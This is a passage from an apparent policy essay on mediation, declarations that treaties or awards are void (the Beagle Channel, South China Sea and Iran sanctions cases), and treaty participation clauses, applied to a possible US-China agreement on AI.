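Fey and Ramsay study a mediator that, unlike Kydd's, knows only what the two sides tell it. In their model, each side may be unsure how bad the other would find a war. The mediator cannot check what it hears or change what either side would gain from a deal, and either side can always reject a settlement and fight. They prove that the two sides could achieve just as much by talking directly, whatever the mediator's motives and however many private meetings it holds.

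In their example, a war would cost one country either 10 or 50 out of 100, with equal probability. If that country admits to a cost of 50 and the mediator passes this on, the rival will demand 40 more than it would from a country with a cost of 10. The country therefore claims a cost of 10 whether or not this is true. If the mediator promises to pass nothing on, the country can safely be honest, but its rival learns nothing. In both cases the rival makes the high demand, and there is a 50% chance of war.

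A mediator in this position needs another source of information. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush sent Robert Gates, then his deputy national security adviser, to Pakistan and India as they moved towards war. According to an account that Fey and Ramsay cite, Gates shared American intelligence and the results of war games, which indicated that neither country would gain from fighting.

### What a mediator can do by keeping secrets

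Hörner and colleagues reach a more hopeful result by changing what the parties hide. In their model, each side is either strong or weak, and only that side knows which. Its strength affects how much both sides would get from a war. The mediator has no information, money or power of its own, and it aims to minimize the risk of war. It hears from each side in confidence and can commit to walking away.

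The following example uses a simplified version of the model from Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*. Two sides dispute something worth 100, and a war would reduce it to 70. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong side would take all 70 from a weak one, while two equal sides would get 35 each. The mediator announces in advance how it will respond to their reports:

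| The two sides' reports | The mediator's response |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 in 62.5% of cases and 50–50 in the rest |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 in half of cases and quits in the rest, which leads to war |

A strong side that receives a 50–50 proposal cannot tell whether its rival is weak. There is a 57% chance that the rival is strong, so fighting would yield 50 on average, and the strong side would lose nothing on average by accepting. The chance that the mediator will quit deters weak sides from claiming to be strong. War breaks out in 12.5% of all cases.

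If the two sides told each other the truth directly, a strong side would insist on 70 from every weak rival. Weak sides would then be more tempted to lie, and deterring them would require a higher chance of war between sides that both claimed to be strong. The lowest risk of war would be 20%. An arbitrator that could enforce its decisions would do no better than the mediator's 12.5%, which is the main finding of Hörner and colleagues.

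This works only if the mediator is willing to quit. A mediator that is unwilling to abandon the talks has the same weakness as the mediator in Kydd's model, and the parties can exploit that weakness.

Casella and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory, using a computer mediator whose rule every player knew. Players admitted weakness more often to the computer than to each other, as the theory predicts, but they did not reach peaceful outcomes more often. The reason can be seen in the example, where a strong side is exactly indifferent between a 50–50 split and fighting. If even a few weak sides claim to be strong, fighting becomes the better choice for a strong side.

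Whether a mediator could help with an AI agreement depends largely on what each government is hiding. A government's fear of an accident, or its willingness to pay for a race, is like the cost of war in Fey and Ramsay's model, and a mediator that only passed messages would add nothing. The quality of its best unreleased AI system is more like military strength, because it affects what both sides could expect from a race. A mediator that learned this from each side in confidence might help, but both governments would have to trust it with some of their closest secrets.

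### What the record of mediation shows

The political scientist William Dixon studied 688 disputes between states and found that mediation made a peaceful settlement more likely. Fey and Ramsay reanalysed his data and separated message-carrying from other kinds of mediation. Where the mediator had no independent information, carrying messages had no significant effect on the chance that a dispute would end. *Third Party Knowledge and Success in Civil War Mediation* (2020) covers peace agreements from 1989 to 2005 and finds that mediators do better when they know the parties and earlier mediation efforts well. Both results fit the theory. But governments that know a dispute well often also have influence over the parties, and that influence may explain their success.

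Evidence on biased mediators has a similar weakness. Kydd cites Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988, in which challengers got less when they were allied with the mediator. They may have believed their ally's warnings, as Kydd would expect, or given in because they depended on the alliance.

Kyle Beardsley's *The Mediation Dilemma* (2011) finds that mediation makes an agreement more likely in the short term but can leave peace more fragile later, particularly when the mediator relied on rewards or threats. Suppose a deal is worth 40 to a government, continuing to fight is worth 45, and a mediator adds aid worth 10 to the deal. The government will sign, but it will want to fight again as soon as the aid stops.

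Comparisons of mediated and unmediated disputes can mislead, because rivals often settle easy disputes themselves and mediators tend to get the harder ones. For example, 70% of 100 easy disputes and 20% of 100 hard ones might end peacefully without mediation, and mediation might raise each rate by 10 percentage points. If mediators take on 20 of the easy disputes and 80 of the hard ones, 40% of the mediated disputes end peacefully, compared with 60% of the others, so mediation looks harmful even though it helps in both groups.

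The same problem affects Beardsley's finding, since hard disputes are more likely to flare up again with or without a mediator. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing disputes of similar difficulty, but they can't measure everything that makes a dispute hard. The need for consent distorts the comparison in the opposite direction, because parties that accept a mediator may already want to settle, as Iran did by late 1980. The mediator then gets credit for an agreement the parties would have reached anyway.

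### Possible mediators between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China already talk to each other about AI, so they do not need a mediator to make contact. A government that wanted one would have good reason to ask privately, so we cannot tell from the public record whether either has asked. Several other bodies have hosted discussions about AI or offered to.

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, is the one with the most detailed case for mediating. Wiaterek, in *Could the Vatican mediate US-China AI peace?*, sets out three ways it might help:

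- The Pontifical Academy of Sciences, whose members include Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, could invite American and Chinese scientists to a study day or week and publish a joint report on AI risks. This would carry little diplomatic risk, but one event would not create a lasting channel and might not affect policy.
- The academy could host the same kind of meeting regularly, perhaps every six months, much as it brought scientists together across the Iron Curtain in the 1980s. Trust could build up over time, if the participants kept coming when relations were bad.
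- Pope Leo XIV could invite officials of both governments to negotiate a binding agreement. This would have the most influence on policy, but the Holy See could not enforce the result, and neither government may want to come.

Only the third of these is mediation. The first two are forms of convening, or at most track-two dialogue, in which experts or former officials meet without speaking for their governments. Wiaterek thinks mediation would probably need the first two as preparation.

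She also points out that the Holy See has no formal diplomatic ties with Beijing. Chinese and Vatican officials can talk to each other, and have had an agreement on the appointment of bishops since 2018. But the Holy See has diplomatic ties with Taiwan, so accepting the pope as a mediator would require China to give an important role to a state that officially recognises the government in Taipei. US Vice President JD Vance has said he would welcome moral leadership on AI from the Church, but that is much less than asking it to mediate.

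The pope is also not neutral on AI. His encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter on Church teaching that he launched in May 2026 alongside Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah, calls for strong regulation of AI and slower development. In September he said AI safety concerns were not "fake news" (ABC News, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*, 2026). If he told Washington that Beijing would accept nothing less than strict limits, American officials could suspect him of arguing for his own position. His views would matter less if he only hosted the talks.

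So far the Holy See has convened a meeting on AI but has not mediated between rivals. In July 2026 it held the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War at Castel Gandolfo, the papal residence near Rome. *Pope's encyclical sparks Vatican summit on AI, nuclear disarmament* (Adibuah, 2026) reports that more than 200 academics, innovators and Nobel laureates were to attend and draft a declaration. They could not commit any government to it. Catholic Culture's *Holy See is open to dialogue on AI, papal message emphasizes* reports that Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, assured a UN summit in Geneva that month of the Holy See's "openness to dialogue". He was speaking generally to everyone present and did not offer to settle a dispute between any two of them.

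Singapore has formal relations with both the United States and China, and experience as a host. In April 2025 it brought together AI safety researchers from several countries, including these two, who agreed on a list of research priorities. Singapore's role there was also to convene, and the subject was chosen to avoid political disputes. Singapore might be a more acceptable host than the Holy See. It would be less useful as a source of information than as a host, because it probably doesn't know more about either country's AI programme than the other country does.

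*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, one of two new United Nations bodies for AI. All 193 member states could attend the session, held in Geneva in July. The United States sent a White House adviser rather than a minister. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in May 2027. The United States and China can state their positions in a forum of this size, but it is poorly suited to the confidential reports that Hörner and colleagues' mediator relies on.

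The other body, a scientific panel of 40 members, is closer to the impartial expert whom Kydd thinks both sides might believe. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, decline to recommend policies because they think this would politicise the panel's evidence. Even without mediating, the panel could change what each government wants from an agreement by persuading both that the danger is greater than they thought. But it depends on what developers disclose and cannot find out what either government is keeping secret.

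China is also setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, and 29 countries have signed the founding agreement. The United States is unlikely to accept mediation by an organisation that its rival founded.

Track-two groups can supply proposals that officials are not ready to make. Thomas Greminger, who runs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, supports one such proposal, a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) describes it as a light framework in which states would agree on definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and joint responses. Either government can study or ignore such an idea without having made or received an offer. However, unofficial participants usually can't say what their leaders would accept.

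A third party might be more useful once the two governments had agreed on limits. Neither would want to stop a training run first, just as neither Iran nor the United States wanted to go first in 1981, when Iranian money was held in escrow until the American hostages were freed. A training run can't be held in escrow, but a country that both governments trusted could house the facility where inspectors re-run samples of each side's computing jobs. It could also certify that both had stopped before either lifted export controls or made other concessions. The country would need technical staff and very good security, and both governments would still have to give it access.

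## Rejection and declared nullity

A party can reject an agreement or ruling after the negotiators, mediators or arbitrators have finished. It may refuse to accept the text, ignore it, temporarily stop complying, or withdraw. It may also declare the agreement or ruling void, claiming that it was never legally valid. A rival's choice among these matters to other governments because each has a different effect on what the parties still owe each other.

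### Five forms of rejection

Declining an offer, as Russia did with the American offer of nuclear talks in 2023, does not change either side's legal duties. Leaving an offer unanswered, as China did with the American proposals on nuclear risk, does not change them either. Silence also lets a government avoid blame for refusing and take up the idea later. It is riskier when a rival claims a right, because a court may later treat a long failure to object as consent.

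The other three forms apply to agreements that a party has already accepted:

| Form | What the party claims | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | The agreement is valid, but the party need not perform it for now | If the law allows it, duties stop for a time. The agreement survives, and the parties must not obstruct its return |
| Withdrawal | The agreement was valid but will stop binding the party | Future duties end, usually after a notice period. What the parties have already done under it stands |
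| Declared nullity | The agreement never bound anyone | If the claim is right, the agreement never had legal force, and the parties may have to undo what they did under it. If it is wrong, every duty remains |

When Russia suspended New START in 2023, the United States called the suspension legally invalid. In 2019, the United States had itself withdrawn from a treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles, after giving the six months' notice the treaty required.

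Suppose one country sells advanced chips to another in return for a cap on training runs, and the buyer wants to end the deal after a year. If the buyer lawfully withdraws, it keeps the chips and can start larger runs once the notice period is over. If the treaty was void from the start, each side can ask the other to restore the earlier position as far as possible, so the seller could ask for the chips back, but the buyer could not recover its year of slower training.

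### When a treaty or an award is void

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the main rules for written treaties between states. It took effect in 1980 and applies only to treaties that its members made after joining, although many of its rules also bind other states as customary law.

The Convention contains eight grounds for invalidating a treaty. A state can argue that it agreed in obvious breach of a fundamental rule of its own law on making treaties, or that its representative exceeded a specific limit that the state had disclosed to the other side. It can also cite a mistake about a fact essential to its consent, fraud by another negotiating state, or another state's bribery of its representative. A state loses the right to use any of these five grounds if it discovers the problem and then continues to treat the treaty as valid.

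The last three grounds are more serious, and later acceptance does not cure them. They are threats against the representative, an unlawful threat or use of force against the state, and conflict with a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot set aside by agreement, such as the ban on genocide. Neither a bad bargain nor a change of government is a ground for invalidity.

A state that wants to use one of these grounds must notify the other parties, give its reasons and normally wait at least three months. If nobody objects, it can declare the treaty void. If another party objects, they must look for a peaceful solution. If they find none within twelve months, either side can take a dispute about a peremptory norm to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court. On the other grounds, either side can only start conciliation, in which a commission recommends a solution that neither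 has to accept. The United States has never ratified the Convention, and China rejected the court and conciliation procedures when it joined, so neither could use them against the other.

An arbitral award is not a treaty, so different grounds apply. The usual list comes from model rules that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 1958. A party can challenge an award if:

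- the tribunal exceeded its powers;
- a member of the tribunal was corrupt;
- the tribunal gave no reasons, or seriously departed from a fundamental rule of procedure;
- the agreement to arbitrate was itself void.

A tribunal's ordinary mistakes of law or fact do not make its award null, since otherwise every losing party could argue its case again. Delay can also defeat a challenge. In 1960 the ICJ upheld the King of Spain's 1906 award on the border between Honduras and Nicaragua, partly because Nicaragua had accepted it for years before objecting.

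### Judging one's own case

Under a long-standing legal principle, nobody may judge their own case. A government that loses an arbitration and then declares the award void seems to do that. If such declarations had legal effect, arbitration would bind only the parties that were happy with the result.

But a tribunal that rules on the limits of its own powers has an interest in the answer, and it can exceed those limits. The loser therefore needs another body to hear a genuine complaint. The model rules of 1958 would have allowed either party to go to the ICJ, but they bind only states that choose to adopt them. The ICJ can hear a dispute between two states only if both have consented, either for that case or in advance.

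Without such a court, the winner can argue that the declaration is wrong but cannot get a ruling to that effect. The loser ignores the award, and other governments decide whether to punish it for doing so. A declaration with no legal merit can therefore keep its political effect for decades.

### The Beagle Channel arbitration

Argentina made such a declaration in 1978 and almost went to war with Chile over it. The dispute concerned Picton, Nueva and Lennox, three small islands near the eastern end of the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America. An 1881 treaty gave Chile all the islands south of the Channel but did not specify where the Channel ended. Chile thought it ran north of the three islands, which would make them Chilean, while Argentina thought it turned south before reaching them.

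Laudy's *The Vatican Mediation of the Beagle Channel Dispute* explains why barren islands mattered so much. States had begun to claim economic rights up to 200 miles from their coasts, so whoever owned the islands might control a large area of the South Atlantic. Both governments also believed there was oil nearby and linked the area to their claims in Antarctica.

In 1967 Chile asked Britain to arbitrate its Beagle Channel dispute with Argentina under a 1902 treaty. Argentina denied that the treaty covered the dispute, but all three countries signed an arbitration agreement on 22 July 1971. The United Nations' *Dispute between Argentina and Chile concerning the Beagle Channel* (1977) contains the agreement, the award and the later diplomatic papers. Five ICJ judges would decide the case under international law, within a defined area, and give reasons for each point. Britain could ratify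 or reject their decision but not alter it. The award would be legally binding and could not be appealed, though the 1902 treaty let a party ask the arbitrator to revise it on narrow grounds, such as a forged document or certain errors of fact.

In March 1972 Argentina gave notice that it was withdrawing from the 1902 treaty. Argentina and Chile agreed that the treaty would still govern the pending case, so this was an ordinary withdrawal that affected only future disputes.

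The judges toured the Channel on ships from both navies in March 1976 and heard arguments in Geneva that autumn. At the end of the hearings their president, Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, warned that a decision under law would almost certainly disappoint one side. He said both sides had accepted that risk in advance, along with the "obligation of honour as well as of law to abide by the result".

The court reached its decision on 18 February 1977, and the parties received it on 2 May, after Queen Elizabeth II had ratified it. All three islands went to Chile. The two countries had nine months to carry out the award.

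In July Chile claimed maritime jurisdiction for 200 miles east of the islands, according to the law review article *Beagle Channel Affair*. In December Argentina made a counter-offer. By Laudy's account, Argentina would apparently have conceded the three islands, but wanted joint ownership of three others further south and an ocean boundary running south from Cape Horn. Chile refused because it considered the southern islands its own. So a few weeks before declaring the award void, Argentina seems to have been willing to accept the award's main result in exchange for other concessions.

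### Argentina's declaration of nullity

On 25 January 1978, about a week before the nine months ran out, Argentina's foreign minister told Chile that his government had decided to declare the award "irrevocably null and void under international law". Argentina did not claim that the 1971 agreement was invalid. It argued that the judges had broken that agreement, and it sorted their alleged faults into six groups. The right-hand column compares each group with the accepted grounds for challenging an award:

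| Argentina's complaint | One of its examples | Closest accepted ground |
|---|---|---|
| The court misstated Argentina's arguments | It gave a false account of where Argentina thought the Channel ran | A serious breach of procedure, at most |
| It gave opinions on disputes outside the case | It commented on islands further south and on the Strait of Magellan | Excess of powers |
| It contradicted itself | It divided small islands in the Channel by one rule and awarded the three larger ones by another | Lack of reasons, at most |
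| It misinterpreted the 1881 treaty | It left a clause on Atlantic islands with no clear meaning | None |
| It made errors of geography and history | It put three western islands on the wrong side of an arm of the Channel | None, though the 1902 treaty allowed revision for some errors of fact |
| It favoured Chile's evidence and arguments | It ignored Argentine evidence about maps | A serious breach of procedure, if proved |

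The second complaint came closest to an accepted ground for nullity, because the 1971 agreement limited the court to a defined area. But the passages Argentina cited were in the court's reasoning, not in its formal ruling. Even if the judges should have left them out, it is hard to see why including them would invalidate the decision on the three islands. The agreement also gave the court, not the parties, the power to interpret its terms.

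Argentina's complaint that the court misstated its arguments has some basis. Argentina said it had placed the Channel's eastern end north of Lennox, whereas the court said Argentina's version of the Channel continued past Lennox to the open sea. However, the boundary Argentina had asked the judges to draw followed that same course and reached the sea between the same two headlands. The judges may have confused the Channel with the boundary, which would be a much less serious error than inventing a claim.

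Much of the rest was an attempt to reargue the case. But nobody ruled on these complaints, so whether they were weak is a matter of opinion.

In the same letter, Argentina proposed talks on all the two countries' boundary disputes. The declaration therefore had a practical purpose, because if the award was void, Chile would have to bargain for islands it had already won. Chile rejected the declaration the next day. Its foreign minister offered to negotiate only the ocean boundaries that the award had left open, and proposed taking any remaining differences to the ICJ.

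A 1972 treaty required Chile and Argentina to send disputes to the ICJ if direct talks failed. But when Chile proposed the Court again in November 1978, Argentina let it know unofficially that going there would be a cause for war, according to Laudy. Chile did not go. It had won the arbitration, but the Court's jurisdiction was little help because Chile expected Argentina to invade if it took the dispute there.

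### The approach to war

Military pressure had begun before the declaration. Keesing's Record of World Events (1978) reports that on 10 January 1978, amid tank and infantry manoeuvres and Chilean naval patrols, the United States offered to help.

On 20 February, Presidents Jorge Videla of Argentina and Augusto Pinochet of Chile signed the Act of Puerto Montt. It set up two joint commissions and left each government's position on the award unchanged, so the governments could talk without deciding whether the award was valid. The first commission finished its work on improving relations by May. The second had six months to settle the boundaries and failed. By November both countries were mobilising.

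Argentina then accepted a Chilean proposal for mediation. On 12 December the foreign ministers met in Buenos Aires and agreed within minutes to ask Pope John Paul II to mediate. Videla had approved the choice, but later that day the military junta stripped him of the authority to make it. Argentina had sent a naval squadron towards the Channel three days earlier, and Chile had followed, according to MIT's *Cascon Case CAR*.

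According to one report that Laudy cites, the invasion was planned for 22 December, but bad weather delayed it by a day. The pope's ambassador in Buenos Aires had warned him of the plan, but the pope apparently expected no attack before Christmas. Around 19 December the American ambassador to Chile passed on intelligence that an invasion was imminent. On the morning of 23 December the pope told both governments that he was sending an envoy.

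According to MIT, Chile accepted the pope's mediation on 21 December and Argentina on 22 December, but Laudy dates Argentina's consent to 5 January. The two dates for Argentina may refer to different steps, since the envoy's first task was only to calm the crisis and carry messages.

### The papal mediation

The envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samoré, crossed the Andes four times in under two weeks. Argentina at first wanted Chile to treat the award as void before mediation could begin, but Chile refused. On 8 January 1979 the foreign ministers signed the Act of Montevideo, which asked the Holy See to mediate and did not mention the award. In a second text, which Samoré had kept back until they arrived to sign, they promised not to use force and to return gradually to the military situation of early 1977.

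The mediation moved to Rome in May. Samoré usually met each delegation alone, questioned it at length, and removed hostile language from proposals before passing them on. He began with fishing and navigation rights and turned to the islands only in May 1980. By September neither side had changed its position on the main question, so the pope's team wrote its own proposal in secret.

The pope presented his proposal on 12 December 1980. He told the ministers that he had added considerations of fairness to legal justice, which the arbitrators had no authority to do. Chile would keep all the islands, while Argentina would get navigation rights and limited facilities on the islands. Chile's territorial waters would be narrow, with a much wider band of Argentine ocean beyond them, and each country would share the resources of its waters with the other. By treating the islands and the sea around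 them as separate questions, the pope could offer Argentina something of value without reversing the arbitrators' award.

The pope asked for answers by 8 January 1981, and Chile accepted his terms that day. Pinochet said they were not entirely satisfactory but that Chile had accepted them because of the pope's "moral force", according to *Beagle Channel Dispute* (Keesing's Record of World Events, 1981).

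Argentina asked for more time and objected that it would get no islands and that Chile would still extend into the Atlantic. Keesing's Record of World Events describes Argentina's answer of 25 March as a rejection. Laudy dates the note to 17 March and says that Argentina expressed grave misgivings but never formally replied. Either way, Argentina treated the pope much more gently than the judges. It needed a legal argument to escape the court's award because it had agreed in advance to obey the court, but it could turn down a mediator's proposal without one. Openly refusing the pope would also have been unpopular in a mostly Catholic country.

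For almost three years the mediators mainly kept the two governments talking. In 1981 Argentina closed the border after a series of spying arrests, and reopened it when the pope appealed. In January 1982 it announced that it would let the 1972 treaty lapse when its ten-year term ended. Argentina was entitled to do this, but the decision put Chile under pressure to sue before the treaty expired. The Vatican worked on the problem for months, and in September both sides agreed to extend the treaty for this dispute alone.

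Argentina had meanwhile invaded the Falkland Islands and lost them to Britain in June 1982. The defeat fatally weakened the junta. In July 1983 a Chilean and an Argentine diplomat met in The Hague and sketched a simpler deal, in which Argentina would give up the Beagle Channel islands and its facilities on them, and Chile would give up its share of the Argentine ocean zone. Raúl Alfonsín, who had promised voters to end the dispute, became Argentina's president that December. The two sides accepted the Vatican's final proposal in June 1984, and Argentine voters approved the treaty in a non-binding referendum. The foreign ministers signed it on 29 November.

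### What the treaty did with the award

The main text of the 1984 treaty, also in the United Nations volume, does not mention the arbitration. But it starts the new ocean boundary at "the end of the existing boundary in the Beagle Channel", a point whose coordinates lie on the eastern edge of the area the judges had considered. Argentina thus accepted the line it had called void without having to say it had been wrong.

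From there the boundary runs less than 25 nautical miles further east before it turns south and then back west to the meridian of Cape Horn. Argentina got none of the islands, but it has the ocean beyond the boundary, most of which Chile had claimed in 1977.

It isn't clear that the declaration won this for Argentina. The day after the declaration, Chile had offered to negotiate the ocean boundary, though fear of war may have made Chile more generous. Argentina did worse than it would have under its own offer of December 1977, since it gained no share of the southern islands. The declaration had also brought both countries close to a war that could have cost far more than the fishing and oil were worth.

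The two governments also tried to prevent a repetition. Under the 1984 treaty, either side can take a dispute to arbitration if direct talks and conciliation fail. Neither can reopen a question they have finally settled, but an arbitrator can decide whether the settlement is valid, so a government that declared it void would no longer be the only judge of that claim.

### Did the mediation settle the dispute?

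In *Chancellors of Chile and Argentina commemorate 40 years of papal mediation*, Chile's Ministry of Foreign Affairs credits the mediation with ending the conflict. There is good evidence that it prevented a war. *The Beagle crisis revisited, 1978*, Arraes's study of Brazilian diplomatic records, reaches that conclusion, and every negotiator Laudy interviewed thought the two countries would have fought in the winter of 1978–79 without the mediation. Negotiators have an interest in believing this, but the naval movements and the reported invasion date support their view.

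A change in Argentina, rather than the mediation, explains why the dispute ended when it did. The pope's proposal of December 1980 already contained the central bargain, islands for Chile and sea for Argentina, but the junta would not accept it. Key Argentine negotiators told Laudy that they could not have reached an agreement before Alfonsín took office. Chile had the same ruler throughout.

The effects of the Falklands defeat are hard to separate from those of the change of government, because the defeat helped to cause the change. The defeat seems to have softened Argentina's position before the government changed, since the junta approved further talks based on the diplomats' sketch of July 1983. But the junta was too weak to complete a deal, and Alfonsín wanted one quickly because he hoped to cut military spending and reduce the influence of the armed forces.

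Alfonsín might have settled with Chile even without the pope's mediation, but he would have had to negotiate terms from the beginning, perhaps after a war. The mediation kept the peace until he took office and left him terms that needed only modest changes. The defeat and the election produced an Argentine government willing to sign.

### China and the South China Sea award

In 2013 the Philippines began an arbitration against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had joined. China refused to take part, arguing that the case was really about who owned islands, which the Convention does not cover, and about maritime boundaries, on which it had opted out of compulsory arbitration in 2006. The tribunal, which had the power to rule on its own jurisdiction, disagreed. On 12 July 2016 it decided that China had no legal basis for historic rights to resources across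 most of the South China Sea. It also found that Mischief Reef, where China had built an artificial island, was in an area where the Philippines had exclusive economic rights.

China declared the award null and void the same day, claiming that the tribunal had exceeded its powers. Unlike most of the grounds Argentina gave, this was an accepted ground for nullity. But the tribunal had already considered and rejected the objection, which China had chosen not to argue at the hearings, and no court could hear an appeal.

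The declaration helped China keep what it already controlled. Its forces stayed on Mischief Reef, and nobody tried to remove them. The then Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, set the award aside for several years, hoping for better relations and Chinese investment. But China did not get the award permanently dropped. Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, has relied on it, and the United States, Japan and others still call on China to comply.

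### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

In 2015 the Security Council agreed to lift UN sanctions on Iran under that year's nuclear deal. If any participant notified the Council that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them off. Any permanent member could veto that vote.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. Only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions off, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Iran, Russia and China called their return void. They argued that the three European governments had broken their own promises under the deal and skipped its dispute procedure, and so had lost the right to trigger the sanctions.

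A similar argument had worked in 2020, when the United States tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran despite having left the nuclear deal in 2018. Thirteen members of the Security Council disputed its right to do so, and UN officials did not act on the American notice. In 2025 most members accepted the European notice, the UN treated the sanctions as restored, and the European Union and Britain quickly reimposed their own measures. The claim of nullity gave Russia and China a legal argument for not enforcing the sanctions, but it did not stop other governments from enforcing them.

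The effect of declaring a decision null depends a good deal on who would have to act for the decision to be carried out. The Philippines could not benefit fully from its award unless China withdrew, so China's refusal was enough to prevent that. Chile already controlled the Beagle islands, so Argentina could have taken them only by force. Sanctions need many governments to enforce them, and each refusal weakens them a little.

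### Little to annul in an AI pledge

Voluntary company pledges and political declarations on AI create no legal duty, so a party that tires of one can abandon it without showing that it was invalid. A company can drop its promise to delay a model, and Washington or Beijing could stop answering messages on their incident channel without offering a legal argument.

Reinterpretation is harder to notice than rejection, because the party still claims to be keeping its word. Under the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in major military decisions, either government could leave an operation to AI and then call the operation minor. A company that promised to pause "frontier" training could continue training and redefine "frontier" to exclude it.

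The closest equivalent to declaring an agreement null is claiming that a conditional pledge never took effect. Suppose a company promises to pause if two named rivals do. One rival stops training new models but continues to improve its existing ones. The company can argue that this rival has not paused, so the promise was never in force. It may be right, but if nobody else has the authority to decide, the company will judge its own case.

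Arguments about nullity would matter more if AI commitments became legally binding. If competing companies signed a contract to slow down, someone might claim that antitrust law made it void. A government that discovered its rival had hidden a powerful model during treaty negotiations might argue that fraud made the treaty invalid. But withdrawing would usually be easier, especially if the treaty had a workable exit clause, because the government would not have to prove the fraud.

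The decision a government is most likely to declare null is an inspectors' finding that it has broken a treaty. It could say the inspectors had exceeded their mandate, as China said of the tribunal in 2016. It would control its own data centres, as China controls Mischief Reef, so it could keep training AI models despite the finding. The other side would probably get further by withholding something it had promised in return, such as advanced chips, than by trying to prove the finding valid.

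## Designing an agreement when a rival stays out or may leave

Withholding a benefit is one of several ways to deal with a rival that keeps refusing. The willing parties can also wait for it to change its mind, restrain themselves unilaterally, or form a smaller group without it. They can draft a treaty that binds nobody until the rival joins, or change the rival's incentives by rewarding members or penalising outsiders.

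An agreement among fewer parties gains more time the further behind the best outsider is. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

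### Minimum participation

Under a minimum-participation clause, a treaty takes effect only when enough states, or certain named states, have ratified it. Suppose each of five states would lose 5 units of value by restraining its AI development, and its restraint would make all five states safer, which is worth 2 units to each.

| States that restrain | Each of them gets | Each of the others gets |
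|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | – |

Each of the five states gets 5 if they all restrain themselves and 0 if none do. But once four have joined a treaty, the fifth gets 8 by staying out and only 5 by joining. Every state does better by staying out whatever the others do, so none joins an ordinary treaty. If the treaty instead binds no one until all five ratify, a state that refuses gets 0 instead of 8, so it does better by joining.

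If the treaty requires all five states to join, one determined refuser can stop it. A threshold of four would let the others go ahead and get 3 each, though each of them would then prefer to be the one left out. If there is a 40% chance that some state will refuse on any terms, requiring all five is also worth 3 to a willing state (60% of 5). If the chance is higher than 40%, the willing states do better with the lower threshold.

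The stricter clause also relies on a threat that the willing states may not carry out. If the fifth state refuses, the other four could still get 3 each by redrafting the treaty without it. A rival that expects this has good reason to hold out.

Negotiators have used several versions of the clause. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed at least eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) needed ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty other states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty names 44 states that must all ratify. It opened for signature in 1996 and has never taken effect, partly because the United States and China signed but did not ratify.

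A clause that sets a minimum level of participation can give one state a great deal of bargaining power. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by developed countries with at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization.

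A treaty limiting frontier AI would probably have to name the United States and China as required members, since the danger comes mainly from the most capable systems. This would protect each from being bound while the other raced, but it would not persuade a government that sees little danger. If one of the five states in the example valued each state's restraint at 0.5 instead of 2, full membership would leave it 2.5 worse off than no treaty, so it would prefer to refuse and let the treaty fail.

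### How earlier treaties won over holdouts

The Montreal Protocol penalised countries that stayed out, unless they could show that they kept to its limits anyway. From 1990 its members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they also had to ban exports to them. Members also agreed to restrict imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators.

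Each new member made the trade bans more expensive for countries still outside, which lost another customer and supplier. South Korea, whose manufacturers exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992. The treaty also rewarded developing countries for joining. They had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to help pay for their switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. It is hard to say how much the trade bans achieved by themselves, because the money came at almost the same time and industry was already developing substitutes.

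China and France already had nuclear weapons when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. China denounced it as a way for the superpowers to keep their monopoly, while France declined to sign but said it would behave as though it had. Both joined in 1992, more than two decades after the treaty took effect. By then the Cold War had ended, and both had a reason to want a vote in 1995, when members were due to decide whether to extend the treaty.

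Joining also required little of them. The treaty counts any state that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, so neither had to give up any warheads. India, Pakistan and Israel would have had to join as states without nuclear weapons, and none has joined.

### When the holdout is a leader in AI

The Montreal bans worked on states that needed the members' goods and markets more than the members needed theirs. AI chips offer similar leverage. According to Scher and colleagues, the American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them.

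If China were the holdout, the other countries could threaten to deny it chips and chipmaking equipment. But the United States and its allies already restrict both, so the threat would add less pressure than it would against a country that could still buy them freely. An offer to relax the controls might be more persuasive.

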